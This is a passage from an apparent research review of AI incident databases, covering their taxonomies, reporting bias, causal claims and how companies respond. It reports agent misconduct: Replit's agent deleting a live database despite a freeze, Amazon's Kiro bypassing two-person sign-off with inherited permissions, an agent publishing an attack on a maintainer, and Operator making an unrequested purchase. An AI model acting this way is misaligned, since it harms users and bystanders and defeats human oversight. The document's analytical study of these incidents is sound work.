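The other rule was that when an incident had more than two harms, the coders kept the two most severe, judging severity partly by the scale of the harmed party. This favours harm to society over harm to a single user, so it probably inflates the share of bystanders somewhat. It's unlikely to reverse the finding, though, because so many of the incidents are deepfakes, and the victim of a deepfake is nearly always someone other than the person who made it.

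### Why the studies disagree about people and technology

*Decoding Real-World Artificial Intelligence Incidents* (Velázquez and colleagues, 2024) used language models to classify 639 incident reports by the type of harm, where it originated and who suffered it. It divided the origins into three layers: the system's own capabilities, its interaction with people, and its wider effects on society. Most incidents came from the human-interaction layer, according to *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025), which later used the same method on 869 incidents.

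Li and colleagues also place failures of use in that layer, so the two studies agree on that point. But Velázquez and colleagues found that the vast majority of incidents harmed the person interacting with the system and that most were not malicious. Li and colleagues attribute the contrast to the difference between generative AI and older kinds, such as programs that score job applicants.

MIT's figures fit that explanation. In MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, malicious actors account for 35% of all incidents but 57% of those from 2025. Systems that generate video, voices or images now account for about half of reported incidents, according to MIT's *incident timeline*. However, Velázquez and colleagues also used software, whereas Li and colleagues coded by hand, and the two groups used different lists of harms. Both found "autonomy" to be the most common harm, but they took the category from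 different taxonomies, so their agreement may be partly in name only.

A newer study, *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), applied the same three layers and got the opposite result. It placed 1,107 of 1,894 incidents (58%) in the capability layer, 472 (25%) in human interaction and 315 (17%) in effects on society. The study started with 9,001 incidents from the AIID, AIAAIC and AIM, but kept only those in which a company that files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission had provided or deployed the system. This rule would include a crash involving Tesla's driver assistance but exclude a scam made with an unidentified voice cloner. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft account for 76% of the sample.

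These studies can't establish whether AI incidents in general come mostly from people or from technology, since the answer changes with the systems and companies in the sample. "Human interaction" is also too broad a label to act on, because it covers both a criminal who clones a voice and a driver who trusts the autopilot too much, and a remedy for one would do little about the other. It's more useful to ask separately what the system did, what the user did, and what the organisation that deployed the system decided.

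### System behaviour: a deleted database

In July 2025 a coding agent made by Replit deleted a company founder's live database. The founder had declared a freeze on changes and repeatedly told the agent not to make any. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) note in *The Agent Incident Registry* that the agent issued several consequential commands without anyone approving each one. A reader can fairly infer that the agent acted against an explicit instruction and had enough access to destroy the data.

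The published accounts leave out most of what an engineer would want to know, including the exact wording of the instructions, the model version, and whether anything besides a sentence in the chat enforced the freeze. As with EchoLeak, the flaw in Microsoft's assistant, the right fix depends on details that outsiders lack. The agent's output after the event included "I deleted the entire database without permission". That matches what happened, but it is generated text, not a log, and it can't establish why the agent ran the commands.

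### User behaviour: a lawyer's citations

In a divorce case in British Columbia, a lawyer cited precedents that ChatGPT had invented. She said she had not realised it could do that. Li and colleagues assign two failure modes to such cases, hallucination for the system's false statement and improper use for the lawyer's failure to check it.

The filing proves that the lawyer relied on the AI system's output, but it does not show what she asked for, which version she used or whether she had noticed any warning. An outsider cannot verify her explanation either, since a lawyer facing a reprimand has an obvious reason to plead ignorance, and haste would produce the same filing.

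Malicious intent is often easier to establish. Someone who imitates an executive's voice to obtain a bank transfer leaves little doubt about their purpose. In these cases, information about the tool tends to be missing, because the victim seldom knows what the criminal used. Li and colleagues found that whenever the program used to make fake nude pictures was known, it ran on an openly available model. They only conjecture that the same is true of most of the unknown programs.

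Some incident records include measurements of what the user did. In a fatal Tesla crash, the driver's hands were on the wheel for 25 seconds of a 37-minute trip. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses the crash as an example of dependence that grew over months of routine Autopilot use. The measurement is much better evidence of overreliance than a newspaper's description would be, but it doesn't establish what the driver believed the car could do.

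### Deployment decisions: an agent with an engineer's access

In 2025 Amazon's coding agent Kiro, assigned to fix a bug, took a service of Amazon's cloud business offline in mainland China for about 13 hours. The customers who lost the service had never used the agent. Wang and colleagues report that Kiro had inherited an engineer's elevated permissions and bypassed the rule that two people must sign off on changes to live systems. Somebody had therefore set up the agent so that it could use the engineer's access.

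The account does not show who set the permissions or whether anyone chose them deliberately. They could have been company policy, a default setting or one engineer's shortcut. The account also does not show whether an engineer with the same access would have made the same mistake, which matters for judging how much the AI contributed.

Wang and colleagues derived 12 failure modes from 695 incidents, and all 12 appeared both where a user took part in every step and where the agent took the lead. They concluded that what people can know, see, stop and undo depends on how an organisation deploys an agent as well as on the model. This seems right for Kiro. But reports so rarely mention approval rules or background activity that the researchers could code only two levels of autonomy. The incidents also involve many products, so they are weak evidence about how one model would fail under two sets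 of rules.

*Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025), an analysis of 202 privacy and ethics incidents, attributes many of them to poor organisational decisions. Such decisions are hard to count using the AI Incident Database's (AIID) own fields because "deployer" is defined broadly. Atherton and McGregor's guide applies the term to anyone who selected, operated, authorised or intentionally used the system, so a bank that installs a chatbot and a criminal who abuses it can appear in the same field. Allmendinger and colleagues reassigned these roles for their study after finding, for instance, that the AIID listed both Meta and hackers who had exploited one of Meta's AI systems as the system's deployers.

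Jiao and colleagues observed in their cases involving children that a failure may come from the model, the design of the interaction or the institution that deploys the system. Many incidents involve more than one of these.

### Incidents involving agents

Kumar and colleagues built the Agent Incident Registry to record details about agents that general incident databases usually lack, such as who took the decisive step or what triggered the incident. Each record must concern a generative system or an autonomous machine, such as a robot or a car. The system must have acted, come under attack, produced output that a person acted on, or gone through a limited security test. At least one feature typical of agents must also have played a part, such as tool use, document retrieval or delegated authority. The curators also need a source they can open and a passage from it that establishes the event.

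The curators exclude deepfakes, disputes over training data, and programs that score or rank people, so their collection lacks much of the malicious use that dominates the data of Li and colleagues. They searched 17 kinds of source, found 602 candidates, and merged duplicates to get 487 records from 2022 to early September 2026.

Each record has labels for the kind of system, its autonomy, what triggered the event, the safeguards in place and the consequences. Another label identifies who took the decisive step. The agent itself acted in 380 records, the AI was the target in 69, and a person acted on its output in 36. The curators also separate harm that really happened from a demonstration that it could happen, and this turns out to depend almost entirely on how the event became public:

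| How the event became public | Records | Records with actual harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack observed in real use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure without any attacker | 92 | 87 |
| Flaw that someone found and disclosed responsibly | 199 | 2 |
| Researchers' demonstration | 86 | 3 |

EchoLeak counts as a demonstration because nobody documented harm to a customer. The AIID's editors would presumably reject many of the 285 records in the last two rows because the failures occurred only in testing.

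Of the 487 records, 184 (38%) involve actual harm. This share depends on who publishes, so it does not measure the risk of using an agent. A generative agent itself acted in 336 records, of which 81 (24%) involve harm. A single independent research site supplied 75 of those 336 records, none involving harm, and leaving them out raises the share to 31%.

The 92 failures without an attacker are probably the registry's most useful finding, because a security team that tests only against attacks would not look for such failures. They include destructive commands, posts that nobody asked the agent to publish, and machines that moved uncontrollably.

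For 390 of the registry's 487 records, the sources do not describe how safeguards performed, and the field for the agent's access to tools is "unknown" in every record. A second reviewer checked all the labels but could see the first reviewer's choices, so there is no measure of independent agreement. Kumar and colleagues also disclose that their employer sells security products for agents, which gives it an interest in what the collection shows.

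Wang and colleagues define an agent more loosely, so their collection of agent incidents looks quite different. It includes voice assistants and chatbots, and 453 of its 695 incidents are at the low level of autonomy. In the most common failure mode, which accounts for 261 incidents, the agent goes beyond what the user asked for. One journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs nearby, and it bought a dozen for about $31 on his card. In another 224 incidents, people could not tell where information came from or whether anyone had checked it.

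### What incident studies are good at

Incident studies can reveal kinds of failure that earlier taxonomies missed. Li and colleagues had to add a category, "overburdening ecosystems", for incidents such as the flood of AI-written stories that led several magazines to close their online submission forms. They assigned it to 26 incidents. Earlier taxonomies covered the long-term loss of human creativity but not the burden on editors who had to sort through the submissions.

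One incident in Wang and colleagues' collection would have been even harder to predict. An agent built on the software OpenClaw submitted code to a project, and a volunteer maintainer rejected it because an AI had written it. The agent then searched for information about the maintainer and published a post accusing him of discriminatory gatekeeping.

Wang and colleagues also checked whether their list of failure modes was close to complete. They took a random sample of 280 incidents that their searches had not returned and found 23 that belonged in the study. All 23 fitted the existing 12 modes. This is good evidence that the list covers the failures in the databases, but a sample from the same databases can't reveal failures they never recorded.

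Reports also show how events unfold across several people and systems. An AI support agent at the software company Cursor, which answered customers as "Sam", attributed a login bug to a nonexistent rule against using several devices. Customers took the reply for an official statement and complained in public, and some reported cancelling their subscriptions. Testing the model alone could have caught the false statement, but the damage also depended on the human name and the official support channel, which such a test would not include.

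Incident collections are especially useful for learning about bystanders. A company that surveys its users will not hear from the woman whose face someone put into a pornographic video, or from the maintainer the agent attacked, but these people appear in news stories, often because they complained.

### Why occurring together is not causing

Li and colleagues describe their analysis as "strictly correlative", but the abstract of an earlier version described most incidents as "caused by" use-related issues. The published version changed this to "associated with". The change matters because a policymaker who reads "caused by" will expect fewer incidents if people use the systems better.

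An incident collection contains mostly cases that went wrong. It can show how often a feature appears among harmful events, but a causal claim needs a comparison with events that have the feature and turn out fine. Suppose that 80 of 100 lawyers who filed invented citations worked alone. If 80% of all lawyers who use chatbots work alone, we would expect that figure even if working alone made no difference.

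Some associations also follow partly from the definitions. Li and colleagues find that malicious use is associated with harm to people other than the user, but they define malicious use as a bad actor using generative AI to help harm others. The number of such incidents is still informative.

Among the Agent Incident Registry's records of generative agents that acted, those about more autonomous agents more often involve actual harm, but this isn't evidence that autonomy causes harm. The share with actual harm is 8% for simple assistants, 24% for semi-autonomous agents and 54% for fully autonomous ones. However, 76 of the 83 records about assistants are disclosed flaws or research demonstrations, which almost never involve harm. Among failures without an attacker, harm occurred in 4 of 4 records for assistants, 16 of 17 for semi-autonomous agents and 13 of 16 for fully autonomous ones. These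 numbers are small and don't rule out that autonomy is dangerous, but they don't show the steep rise seen in the overall figures.

In *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents*, De Miguel Velázquez, Šćepanović and colleagues (2026) tried to identify causes more directly. They asked 202 workers which traits an AI system should have for particular tasks, such as whether it should be imaginative or practical. A language model then read news reports of workplace incidents and judged whether the system had shown the opposite trait, and whether the incident would still have happened if it had shown the preferred one. From these judgments, they concluded that such mismatches caused 83% of workplace incidents.

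The second question is the right one to ask, but it usually can't be answered from a news report. A language model can judge whether a more practical system would plausibly have avoided the harm, though that is much weaker evidence than observing a system that did. The researchers also attributed 74% of the mismatched tasks to developers because 197 surveyed developers preferred the unwanted traits. Those developers were a general sample, not the people who had built the systems in the reports.

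Causal claims about a single event can be much stronger. If the lawyer in British Columbia had looked up her precedents, she would have found that they did not exist and presumably would not have cited them. But her case doesn't show that teaching people about AI would prevent many such filings, as Li and colleagues hope when they recommend basic AI literacy. The effect of such teaching depends on how many lawyers don't know that chatbots invent cases, and how many know but don't check.

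## What incident collections show about ethics and responsibility

Some researchers compare incident records with published ethical guidelines to see whether the principles match what goes wrong in practice. Others study what happened afterwards, such as whether anyone apologised, paid compensation or changed the system.

### Matching incidents to principles

Wei and Zhou (2022), in *AI Ethics Issues in Real World*, coded 150 incidents from 2010 to 2021, mostly from the AIID. They thought existing guidelines were too vague to help developers and wanted a list of concrete problems. They created their categories as they read the reports, arriving at 13 application areas and eight ethical issues. Service robots, a category that included factory machines and chatbots, had the most incidents (31), followed by language and vision models (27) and autonomous driving (17).

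The most common ethical issue was bad performance (48 incidents), followed by racial discrimination (38), physical safety (32), unfair evaluation (22), gender discrimination (19), privacy (12), illegal or unethical use (11) and mental health (4). An incident could raise several issues.

Wei and Zhou then compared their eight issues with the three most common principles in a review by Anna Jobin and colleagues of 84 guideline documents: transparency, justice and fairness, and non-maleficence (avoiding harm). They matched justice and fairness to racial and gender discrimination, and non-maleficence to physical safety, which ranked third among the issues, as non-maleficence did among the principles. None of the issues corresponded to transparency, but Wei and Zhou argued that many incidents happened because nobody could explain how the system worked.

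Wei and Zhou concluded that the guidelines and the incidents were consistent. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it's hard to see what result would have counted as a mismatch. Non-maleficence covers almost any harm, so it's probably a coincidence that it ranks third on one list and physical safety ranks third on the other. Some of the incidents have little to do with ethics. For example, they included Elon Musk's admission that robots had slowed Tesla's production under bad performance.

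Later studies have started from principles instead. *AI for All* (2024) searched the AIID and AIAAIC for incidents related to diversity and inclusion. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* defined an ethical incident as a violation of any of 11 principles drawn from guidelines. This definition makes the moral standard explicit, but the resulting collection can't be used to test whether the principles are the right ones, because it leaves out incidents that violate none of them.

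The 2025 study also shows how much findings depend on the available categories. Among its incidents from 2023 and 2024, the most prominent organisational cause was a lack of informed consent or transparency, a category Wei and Zhou did not have. The most common type of incident was fake or non-consensual imagery and impersonation, which partly reflects the spread of generative AI since Wei and Zhou's study. The selection was incomplete because the researchers relied on AIAAIC's own "privacy" and "ethics" labels. When they checked 20 reports without those labels, 12 met their definitions.

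### Who responded, and to whom

Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) argued in *From Incidents to Insights* that news reports are a good source on how companies, victims and lawmakers behave after an AI failure. They accepted that the reports contain too little technical detail to help engineers avoid repeating the failure. In March 2025 they downloaded the AIID's 962 incidents and 4,743 reports.

The editors of the AI Incident Database (AIID) began tagging some reports as responses in 2023. At the time, they defined a response as an official public statement from an organisation or person allegedly responsible for developing or deploying the system. In one example on the database's page about responses, the editors credit Facebook with clearly explaining how a group called The BL had manipulated people on Facebook's services, but note that the company did not explain how it would prevent a repeat.

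Richards and her colleagues found 163 tagged reports about 48 incidents, and read all 638 reports about those incidents. Only five of the 163 met the definition. The others recorded what victims, parents or lawmakers did, or quoted a spokesperson answering questions from a journalist or regulator. For example, when *Sports Illustrated* faced accusations of publishing articles by fake, AI-generated authors, a spokesperson for its publisher blamed the company that supplied the articles.

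Microsoft published an official response in a blog post after its chatbot Tay posted racist messages on Twitter within a day of its release. Another company responded officially after its security robot collided with a 16-month-old boy in a shopping centre. The companies said they intended to learn from the incidents but did not explain what they had learned.

Richards and colleagues found that the same organisation had developed and deployed the system in 45% of all incidents, but in only 33% of those with responses. Neither the developer nor the deployer was known in 9.4% of all incidents, but in 29% of those with responses. The researchers concluded that having an identifiable responsible party does not make a response more likely.

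The first difference is about 16 incidents where one would expect 22, which could easily be chance. The second, about 14 incidents where one would expect 5, is too large to attribute to chance. But nobody knew who was responsible in those cases, so the tagged responses came from other people, many of whom demanded action. These responses are better evidence of public outcry than of accountability.

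Comparing similar incidents is more informative. Microsoft and Google both responded when their own chatbots produced offensive or biased output. But the researchers found no response from large technology companies when another business deployed their language models, as with an AI-written sitcom that Twitch suspended over a transphobic scene. Responses also seem to depend on who was harmed. Microsoft published a blog post after Tay offended users, but it opened an inquiry within a month when one of its systems harmed an organisation.

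Responses were also more substantial when there was legal pressure. In seven of the incidents with responses, the company that developed the system also deployed it, and users were harmed. Authorities held the company to account in three of these incidents, under laws such as those on trade and data protection. In the other four, users mostly got a statement or a temporary shutdown of a feature. Detroit police changed their rules on facial recognition after three false arrests and a successful lawsuit.

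Public anger can have a similar effect even when nobody can identify the culprit. After students at a high school in Westfield, New Jersey, reportedly shared AI-generated nude images of their classmates, parents organised, the police investigated and members of Congress reintroduced a bill on such images.

These patterns are plausible, but each is based on a few cases, and the comparison between users and organisations relies largely on one pair. An incident without a tag may also have had a response that nobody submitted. Atherton and McGregor's October 2026 guide widened the definition of a response to any concrete action taken because of the incident, including by courts, insurers and victims. This definition matches what editors were already tagging. It also means a rise in tagged responses would not show that companies had become more responsive.

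### How common each response is

Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Fails, What's Next?*, studied responses on a much larger scale. They collected 9,705 entries from the AIID, AIAAIC and the OECD's AIM, with one news article for each. They used a language model, GPT-5-mini, to extract every action that the article described as a reaction to the incident. This yielded 6,902 entries with at least one such action, of which the researchers classified 6,893.

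The researchers began with an MIT taxonomy of 23 kinds of measures for reducing AI risk, compiled from published frameworks. Those frameworks mostly describe what an organisation should plan in advance, so they have no category for lawsuits or denials. The researchers added nine subcategories, for a total of 32 in eight broad categories. The model could assign up to five subcategories to each entry. The table gives the range across the three collections for some of the main types.

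| Type of response | Share of classified entries |
|---|---|
| Investigation of the incident | 30–43% |
| Reporting of the incident | 29–42% |
| Action by courts, police, regulators or lawmakers | 34–45% |
| Restriction or withdrawal of the system | 20–25% |
| Compensation or another financial or market measure | 13–16% |
| Training or support for people | 11–17% |
| Denial or avoidance | 3–4% |

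These figures differ from the earlier study's mainly because the two studies define a response differently. Richards and colleagues found tagged responses in 5% of the AIID's incidents, whereas GPT-5-mini found some response in 95% of its entries. The AIID's tag was meant for official statements by the party responsible, while Popchanovska and colleagues counted actions by anyone, including promises that a company may never have kept. Neither figure measures how often anyone fixed the problem.

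The low share for denial is also misleading, because news reports rarely mention an organisation's silence and the taxonomy classes legal defences as court action. Air Canada, for example, argued before a tribunal that its website chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay a customer about C$812. The taxonomy would not require the argument to be counted as a denial.

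GPT-5-mini's labels agreed well with those of two human annotators (kappa 0.84 and 0.88), who agreed somewhat less with each other (0.76). But the model and the annotators saw only the subcategories' names, not their definitions, so this agreement doesn't show that the labels follow the taxonomy's rules. Some labels plainly don't fit, including one that classifies an executive's reply to a protester, "I heard your protest, thank you," as a denial.

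### From a record to a moral judgement

A moral conclusion about an incident needs a principle as well as facts. In one AIID record, a Louisiana sheriff's office relied on a false facial recognition match, which led to the arrest of an innocent man in Georgia. The conclusion that the police wronged him depends on a principle such as "officers should check a match before they arrest anyone". The record can help show that the police breached this principle and who suffered, and later reports can show whether anybody was held responsible. Neither source explains why the principle is right or how to weigh it against the benefits of catching more thieves.

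Cases can still influence principles. Knight, McGrath and colleagues describe guidelines as a resource for reasoning from one case to similar ones. People can also revise a guideline because of a strong judgement about a case. Philosophers call this back-and-forth reflective equilibrium. The judgement comes from the people who read the record, and it depends partly on which records they read. In a class exercise from *The AI Incident Database as an Educational Tool* (2023), each student chose whichever of ten incidents caught their attention, then noted who was responsible and who was harmed. That is a good way to start a discussion, but striking cases are not necessarily the most important ones.

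Counting incidents does not show which harms matter most. Wei and Zhou found 48 incidents of bad performance, such as slow factory robots, and four involving mental health, including Amazon recommendations that had reportedly encouraged suicide. Few people would conclude that bad performance matters twelve times as much. MIT's severity scores help compare harms within a category, such as two financial losses, but comparing a severe loss of privacy with a severe injury still requires a moral judgement about how much each matters.

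A lack of incidents does not show that a principle is unnecessary. People may be following it, or violations may be hard to notice.

### Gemini's historical pictures

In 2024 Google's Gemini chatbot produced pictures of racially diverse Nazis. The basic facts were not in dispute, because Google acknowledged that the chatbot was generating inaccurate historical images. Google said it was working on a fix, and that showing a wide range of people was generally good but Gemini was "missing the mark" here.

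People who accept these facts can still disagree about what was wrong. Some might object that the pictures misrepresent who committed Nazi crimes. Others might see racial or political bias in a system that changes people's race without being asked. In its statement, Google treats the incident as a good aim badly carried out. Someone else might consider it an embarrassing bug that harmed nobody, since most users would notice the mistake.

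A coder using Wei and Zhou's categories would have to choose between bad performance and racial discrimination, or apply both. With any of these choices, the coder would partly be taking a side, and more news reports about the pictures would not show which choice is right.

Moral argument can make some progress here. If a user asks for a picture of a doctor, there is a good case for variety, because doctors vary and showing only white men reinforces a stereotype. If the user asks for a German soldier in 1943, accuracy seems more important. This suggests that fairness and accuracy conflict less often than the incident made it seem, but we reach that conclusion by thinking about what users are asking for, not from the incident record.

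### Victims, allegations and descriptions

Recording incidents also raises ethical questions. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to tag a harmed group first and to name a person only when that materially improves the record. They favour anonymity for someone whose name adds nothing, such as an elderly scam victim, but consider naming more appropriate for a person who is central to the event or brings a public lawsuit. They also ask researchers not to identify private victims just because the database names them.

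Naming people in incident records can harm them. The AI Incident Database's *Minorities* page names the man arrested in Georgia. He is central to the event, but anyone who searches for him may now find his name beside an alleged theft he had nothing to do with. A similar problem arises with a Norwegian man, because ChatGPT falsely stated that he had killed two of his sons. Popchanovska and colleagues describe that case without naming him, and their analysis does not need his name.

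The reasons for keeping victims anonymous apply much less to companies. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* leaves AI systems and organisations unnamed to stay impartial. This avoids unfair blame, but makes it harder for readers to see who was held responsible for a harm, which is one of the main things such research can show.

The AIID's guide tells editors to write "allegedly" when a lawsuit is pending or has been settled without an admission, and to state a violation as fact once a court or regulator has found one. Recording allegations this way is better than waiting for a ruling, because many victims never get one and serious warnings would stay hidden in the meantime. In 2025, for example, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had given him details of suicide methods.

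Careful wording in incident records is easily lost when software turns the records into data. Popchanovska and colleagues had a second language model check 375 extracted statements against their sources. It judged 50 of them unfaithful, mostly because they had dropped a qualification or the name of whoever made the claim. Counting such statements gives an accusation the same weight as a court's finding. Researchers could reduce the problem by recording separately whether each claim is alleged, admitted, proven or rejected, and then checking whether their results change when they leave out the allegations.

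Editors and coders may also describe a harm in terms that the people affected would not use. The AIID's *Minorities* page lists the false arrest alongside violent pictures of minority groups from a Microsoft image generator. The shared label helps users search but gives little information about what happened to either group of victims. Atherton and McGregor warn editors against applying one country's assumptions about privacy, dignity or harm everywhere, and recommend local reporting as a partial remedy.

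Labels for causes can also imply a judgement. More than 56,000 South Korean parents opposed a plan for AI-powered textbooks, and critics worried about children's development and overreliance on AI. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* classifies the cause of this incident as the public's "lack of trust" in AI, though the parents would probably have blamed the plan.

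## Which incidents get recorded and which do not

Most harms involving AI probably never reach a database. An event gets into one only if somebody notices the harm and connects it to AI, a reporter covers it in a language the database monitors, and an editor or classifier accepts it. Some kinds of event get through these stages much more easily than others, which distorts the record. Researchers call this reporting bias.

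Modest differences at each stage compound. Suppose that 1,000 voice-cloning scams and 1,000 unfair loan rejections by a scoring program happen in a year. Victims notice 60% of the scams and 20% of the rejections. Of those who notice, 50% of the scam victims and 10% of the loan applicants connect the harm to AI. The press then covers 10% of the remaining scams and 5% of the remaining rejections. A database that accepts every story will contain 30 scams and one loan rejection, a thirtyfold difference, although the rates at no single stage differed by more than fivefold.

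These percentages are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. There is, however, some evidence about which events get lost at each stage.

### Noticing a harm and linking it to AI

Other high-risk industries systematically record near misses, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system that does this for AI. They also point out that the signs of an incident are often split between companies, so the developer of a model, the firm that builds an app on it and the cloud provider may each see part of the problem without recognising it.

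Harms that reach a database can take a long time to get there. Allmendinger and colleagues measured the gap between the date a harm began and the date under which a database lists it, for incidents where they knew both. The median gap was 117 days, and for a quarter of incidents it was more than 485 days. The typical delay may well be longer, because these figures leave out incidents with no known starting date, and slow harms are the hardest to date. Counts for the most recent year therefore lack many incidents that will surface later.

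Harms that people notice but never attribute to AI don't get recorded in AI incident databases, so there is little direct evidence about them. This gap fairly clearly biases the databases toward visibly automated systems, such as driverless cars, over less visible ones, such as programs that rank people.

It is also often unclear whose system was involved. Of the 3,828 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues classed as malicious use, 1,706 had no company listed as the AI's provider or deployer. These incidents are in the databases, but any study that sorts incidents by company leaves them out. Malicious use made up 43% of all the incidents Allmendinger and colleagues collected, but only 8% of those they could match to a company's financial filings.

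### What reporters cover

McGregor observed that the incidents with the most news reports are typically the more damaging or sensational ones. The harms that make the news also vary by country. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) compared English-language coverage of AI in six countries between January 2022 and October 2024. The language model GPT-4o found 12,385 articles that described negative effects of AI and sorted those effects into MIT's seven risk domains. The table gives the share of each country's articles that mentioned each of four domains. An article could mention more than one.

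| Country | Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Malicious use | Discrimination and toxicity | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 37.3% | 31.1% | 20.2% | 19.5% |
| United Kingdom | 36.8% | 38.0% | 21.2% | 18.4% |
| Australia | 34.5% | 38.6% | 20.5% | 21.9% |
| South Africa | 44.6% | 32.5% | 24.2% | 18.9% |
| India | 28.9% | 34.5% | 15.5% | 16.4% |
| Israel | 25.1% | 34.9% | 25.9% | 15.4% |

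Someone who built an incident database from South African newspapers would probably conclude that AI mostly causes economic harm, while someone who used Australian newspapers would worry more about criminals. Only 9.3% of all articles mentioned human-computer interaction, the least covered domain, which includes relying too much on AI and losing one's independence to it.

These differences don't prove that reporters are biased, because AI may do different things in different countries. The articles include predictions as well as events. The researchers could download only 17.5% of the articles they identified, partly because of paywalls, so the sample over-represents free news sites.

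The comparison within the United States is better evidence of editorial choice because all the outlets had the same national events to choose from. Malicious use appeared in 43.1% of articles from right-wing outlets and 36.2% of those from left-wing outlets. Discrimination and toxicity appeared in 36.1% of right-wing articles and 24.9% of left-wing ones, while socioeconomic and environmental harm appeared in 25.7% of right-wing articles and 36.7% of left-wing ones.

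Right-wing and left-wing outlets also used the same categories for quite different stories. Under discrimination, right-wing outlets reported that Google's Gemini had portrayed the founding fathers as people of colour, and that ChatGPT might be skewed against conservatives. Left-wing outlets reported on mortgage algorithms that rejected applicants of colour, and on a false facial recognition match that led to the wrongful arrest of a woman who was eight months pregnant. A database that drew on both would have a large discrimination category, and readers could learn very little about its contents from the label alone.

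Reporters' interests change over time too. *Cluster Analysis of AI Incident Journalism* (Chen, Shen and Sivasubramanian, 2024), published on the AIID's blog, used software to group the AIID's news reports by topic. In 2015 and 2016, robots, self-driving cars, and racism and sexism in search engines dominated the reports. Coverage of robots fell sharply after 2018, and by 2019 attention had moved to systems with wider social effects, such as predictive policing. From 2023 generative AI was the dominant topic. Self-driving cars formed a clear cluster throughout.

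Chen and colleagues attribute the decline in robot stories to a change in journalists' focus. That seems likely, but the reports alone can't rule out that robots had fewer accidents.

The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* studies the same question by sorting the articles in AIM into 14 themes, including synthetic media, child safety, cyberattacks, privacy and health. Some themes took up a growing share of the coverage, some a shrinking share, and others came and went. A theme's share can shrink even when the number of stories about it grows. For example, if privacy stories rose from 100 out of 500 to 150 out of 1,500, their share would halve.

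In a presentation on AIM's data, the OECD reported that the number of incidents is rising but has stayed stable relative to all the AI-related events its system detects in the news. We would expect this pattern if AI use and its harms were spreading together, but also if newspapers had hired more technology reporters.

The way a story is written can also keep incidents from being recorded individually. Paeth and colleagues note that journalists sometimes merge separate events into a larger narrative and leave out the details an editor needs to record each one. For example, the AIID has a separate record for one piece of Russian disinformation, a deepfake that targeted Ukraine's first lady, Olena Zelenska, because there was enough reporting on it. Other Russian fakes appear only in a record about a whole campaign.

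### Language and the editor's decision

The cluster of incidents from Kosovo entered the AIID only because Atherton happened to search the local press, which suggests how many incidents a language barrier can keep out of the database. Other small countries may have just as many that nobody has looked for.

Software only partly helps with this. AIM draws some incidents from foreign-language articles, such as a Greek report that Meta was still collecting data on users under 18 for its advertising systems. However, the OECD describes AIM's sources as "reputable international news outlets", which few small-town papers would be. Allmendinger and colleagues combined AIM with the AIID and AIAAIC and concluded that the combined data still over-represents large companies from English-speaking countries.

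The last stage depends on an editor's rules and available time. The AIID took in fewer reports in 2022, which Chen and colleagues attribute to limits in data collection rather than a real fall in incidents. A researcher who plotted incidents by year without knowing this might conclude that AI became safer in 2022 and then suddenly more dangerous when ChatGPT arrived.

### Why slow, private and diffuse harms go missing

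In December 2018 a machine in an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey punctured a can of bear repellent, and 24 workers went to hospital. The incident is one of the AIID's earliest records, and it had nearly all the features that help a harm get recorded: it happened at a particular time and place, emergency services responded, officials investigated, and it was unusual enough for newspapers to cover.

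A harm that builds up slowly, such as doctors losing a skill because software does the work for them, is harder to record. It doesn't happen on a particular day, so there is no obvious time to write about it. Editors also have trouble because a record needs a date and an event, and AIAAIC's definition of an incident includes the word "sudden".

Private harms go unrecorded because the people who know about them have reasons to keep quiet. Someone who followed a chatbot's bad advice about a marriage may be embarrassed, and a company that caught a costly mistake internally has little to gain from publicity. Harms spread across many people also go unrecorded, because each victim loses too little to complain. If a shopping site's algorithm overcharged a million people by a dollar each, hardly anyone would call a journalist.

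Legal action makes a harm much easier to report because a lawsuit names the parties, gives dates, and provides documents that a reporter can quote without having to prove the claims. Reporters have no such record for harms that hardly anyone can sue over, such as the effects of disinformation on public debate.

Slow or diffuse harms are sometimes recorded. Allmendinger and colleagues' collection includes an incident from November 2024 in which changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. The victims could measure their loss, and it probably helped that they were journalists.

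### How categories can hide a subject

An incident can be in a database and still be hard to find. In *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, Ledford (2025) searched AIM and the AIID for incidents affecting workers to see whether policymakers could use these databases to learn about AI in the workplace.

AIM classifies incidents by affected group, and one of the groups is "workers". Ledford selected this group for the United States from January 2023 to 1 August 2024 and found 600 incidents with 6,744 news reports. AIM had marked 35% of these incidents as future threats, compared with 25% for the whole database. The "workers" label also covered people who build AI, such as engineers under pressure to finish a system. The incidents were concentrated in arts and entertainment, partly because the Hollywood strikes received heavy coverage. Ledford warns that this concentration is weak evidence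 of how exposed each industry is.

The AIID had no filter for workers, so Ledford downloaded all 721 incidents and searched the news reports for seven terms, such as "hiring", "firing" and "workplace". The search found about 126 incidents. After reading the reports, Ledford judged that 57 of them were about AI's effects on labour.

We can't tell from the two totals which database contains more harm to workers. The 600 were labeled by software and include threatened harms that had not yet happened. The 57 include only harms or risks that AI had already brought to a workplace, and one person, Ledford, chose them using a fairly strict rule that excluded, for instance, problems with unemployment benefits and most deepfakes.

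Such incidents are difficult to find by keyword. "Scheduling" found six incidents, all about labour, but missed the rest. "Compensation" found 33, of which only 11 were relevant, because the word also appears in stories about payments to consumers. Ledford found each of the 57 incidents because at least one news report about it contained one of the seven search terms, but fewer than a third of all the reports about these incidents did. The search would have missed an incident whose only report used "layoffs" or "wages" instead, so 57 is best read as a minimum.

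CSET's labels for the AIID were not much help in finding labour problems, because they record the system's task, such as "chatbot" or "resume reading", but not whose work it took over. One of Ledford's examples is a helpline for people with eating disorders that used chatbots instead of human staff. The label "chatbot" does not identify the staff or the emotional work they did. A policymaker who searched for labour problems and found few might conclude that there were few, without realising that the people who designed the categories did not have workers in mind.

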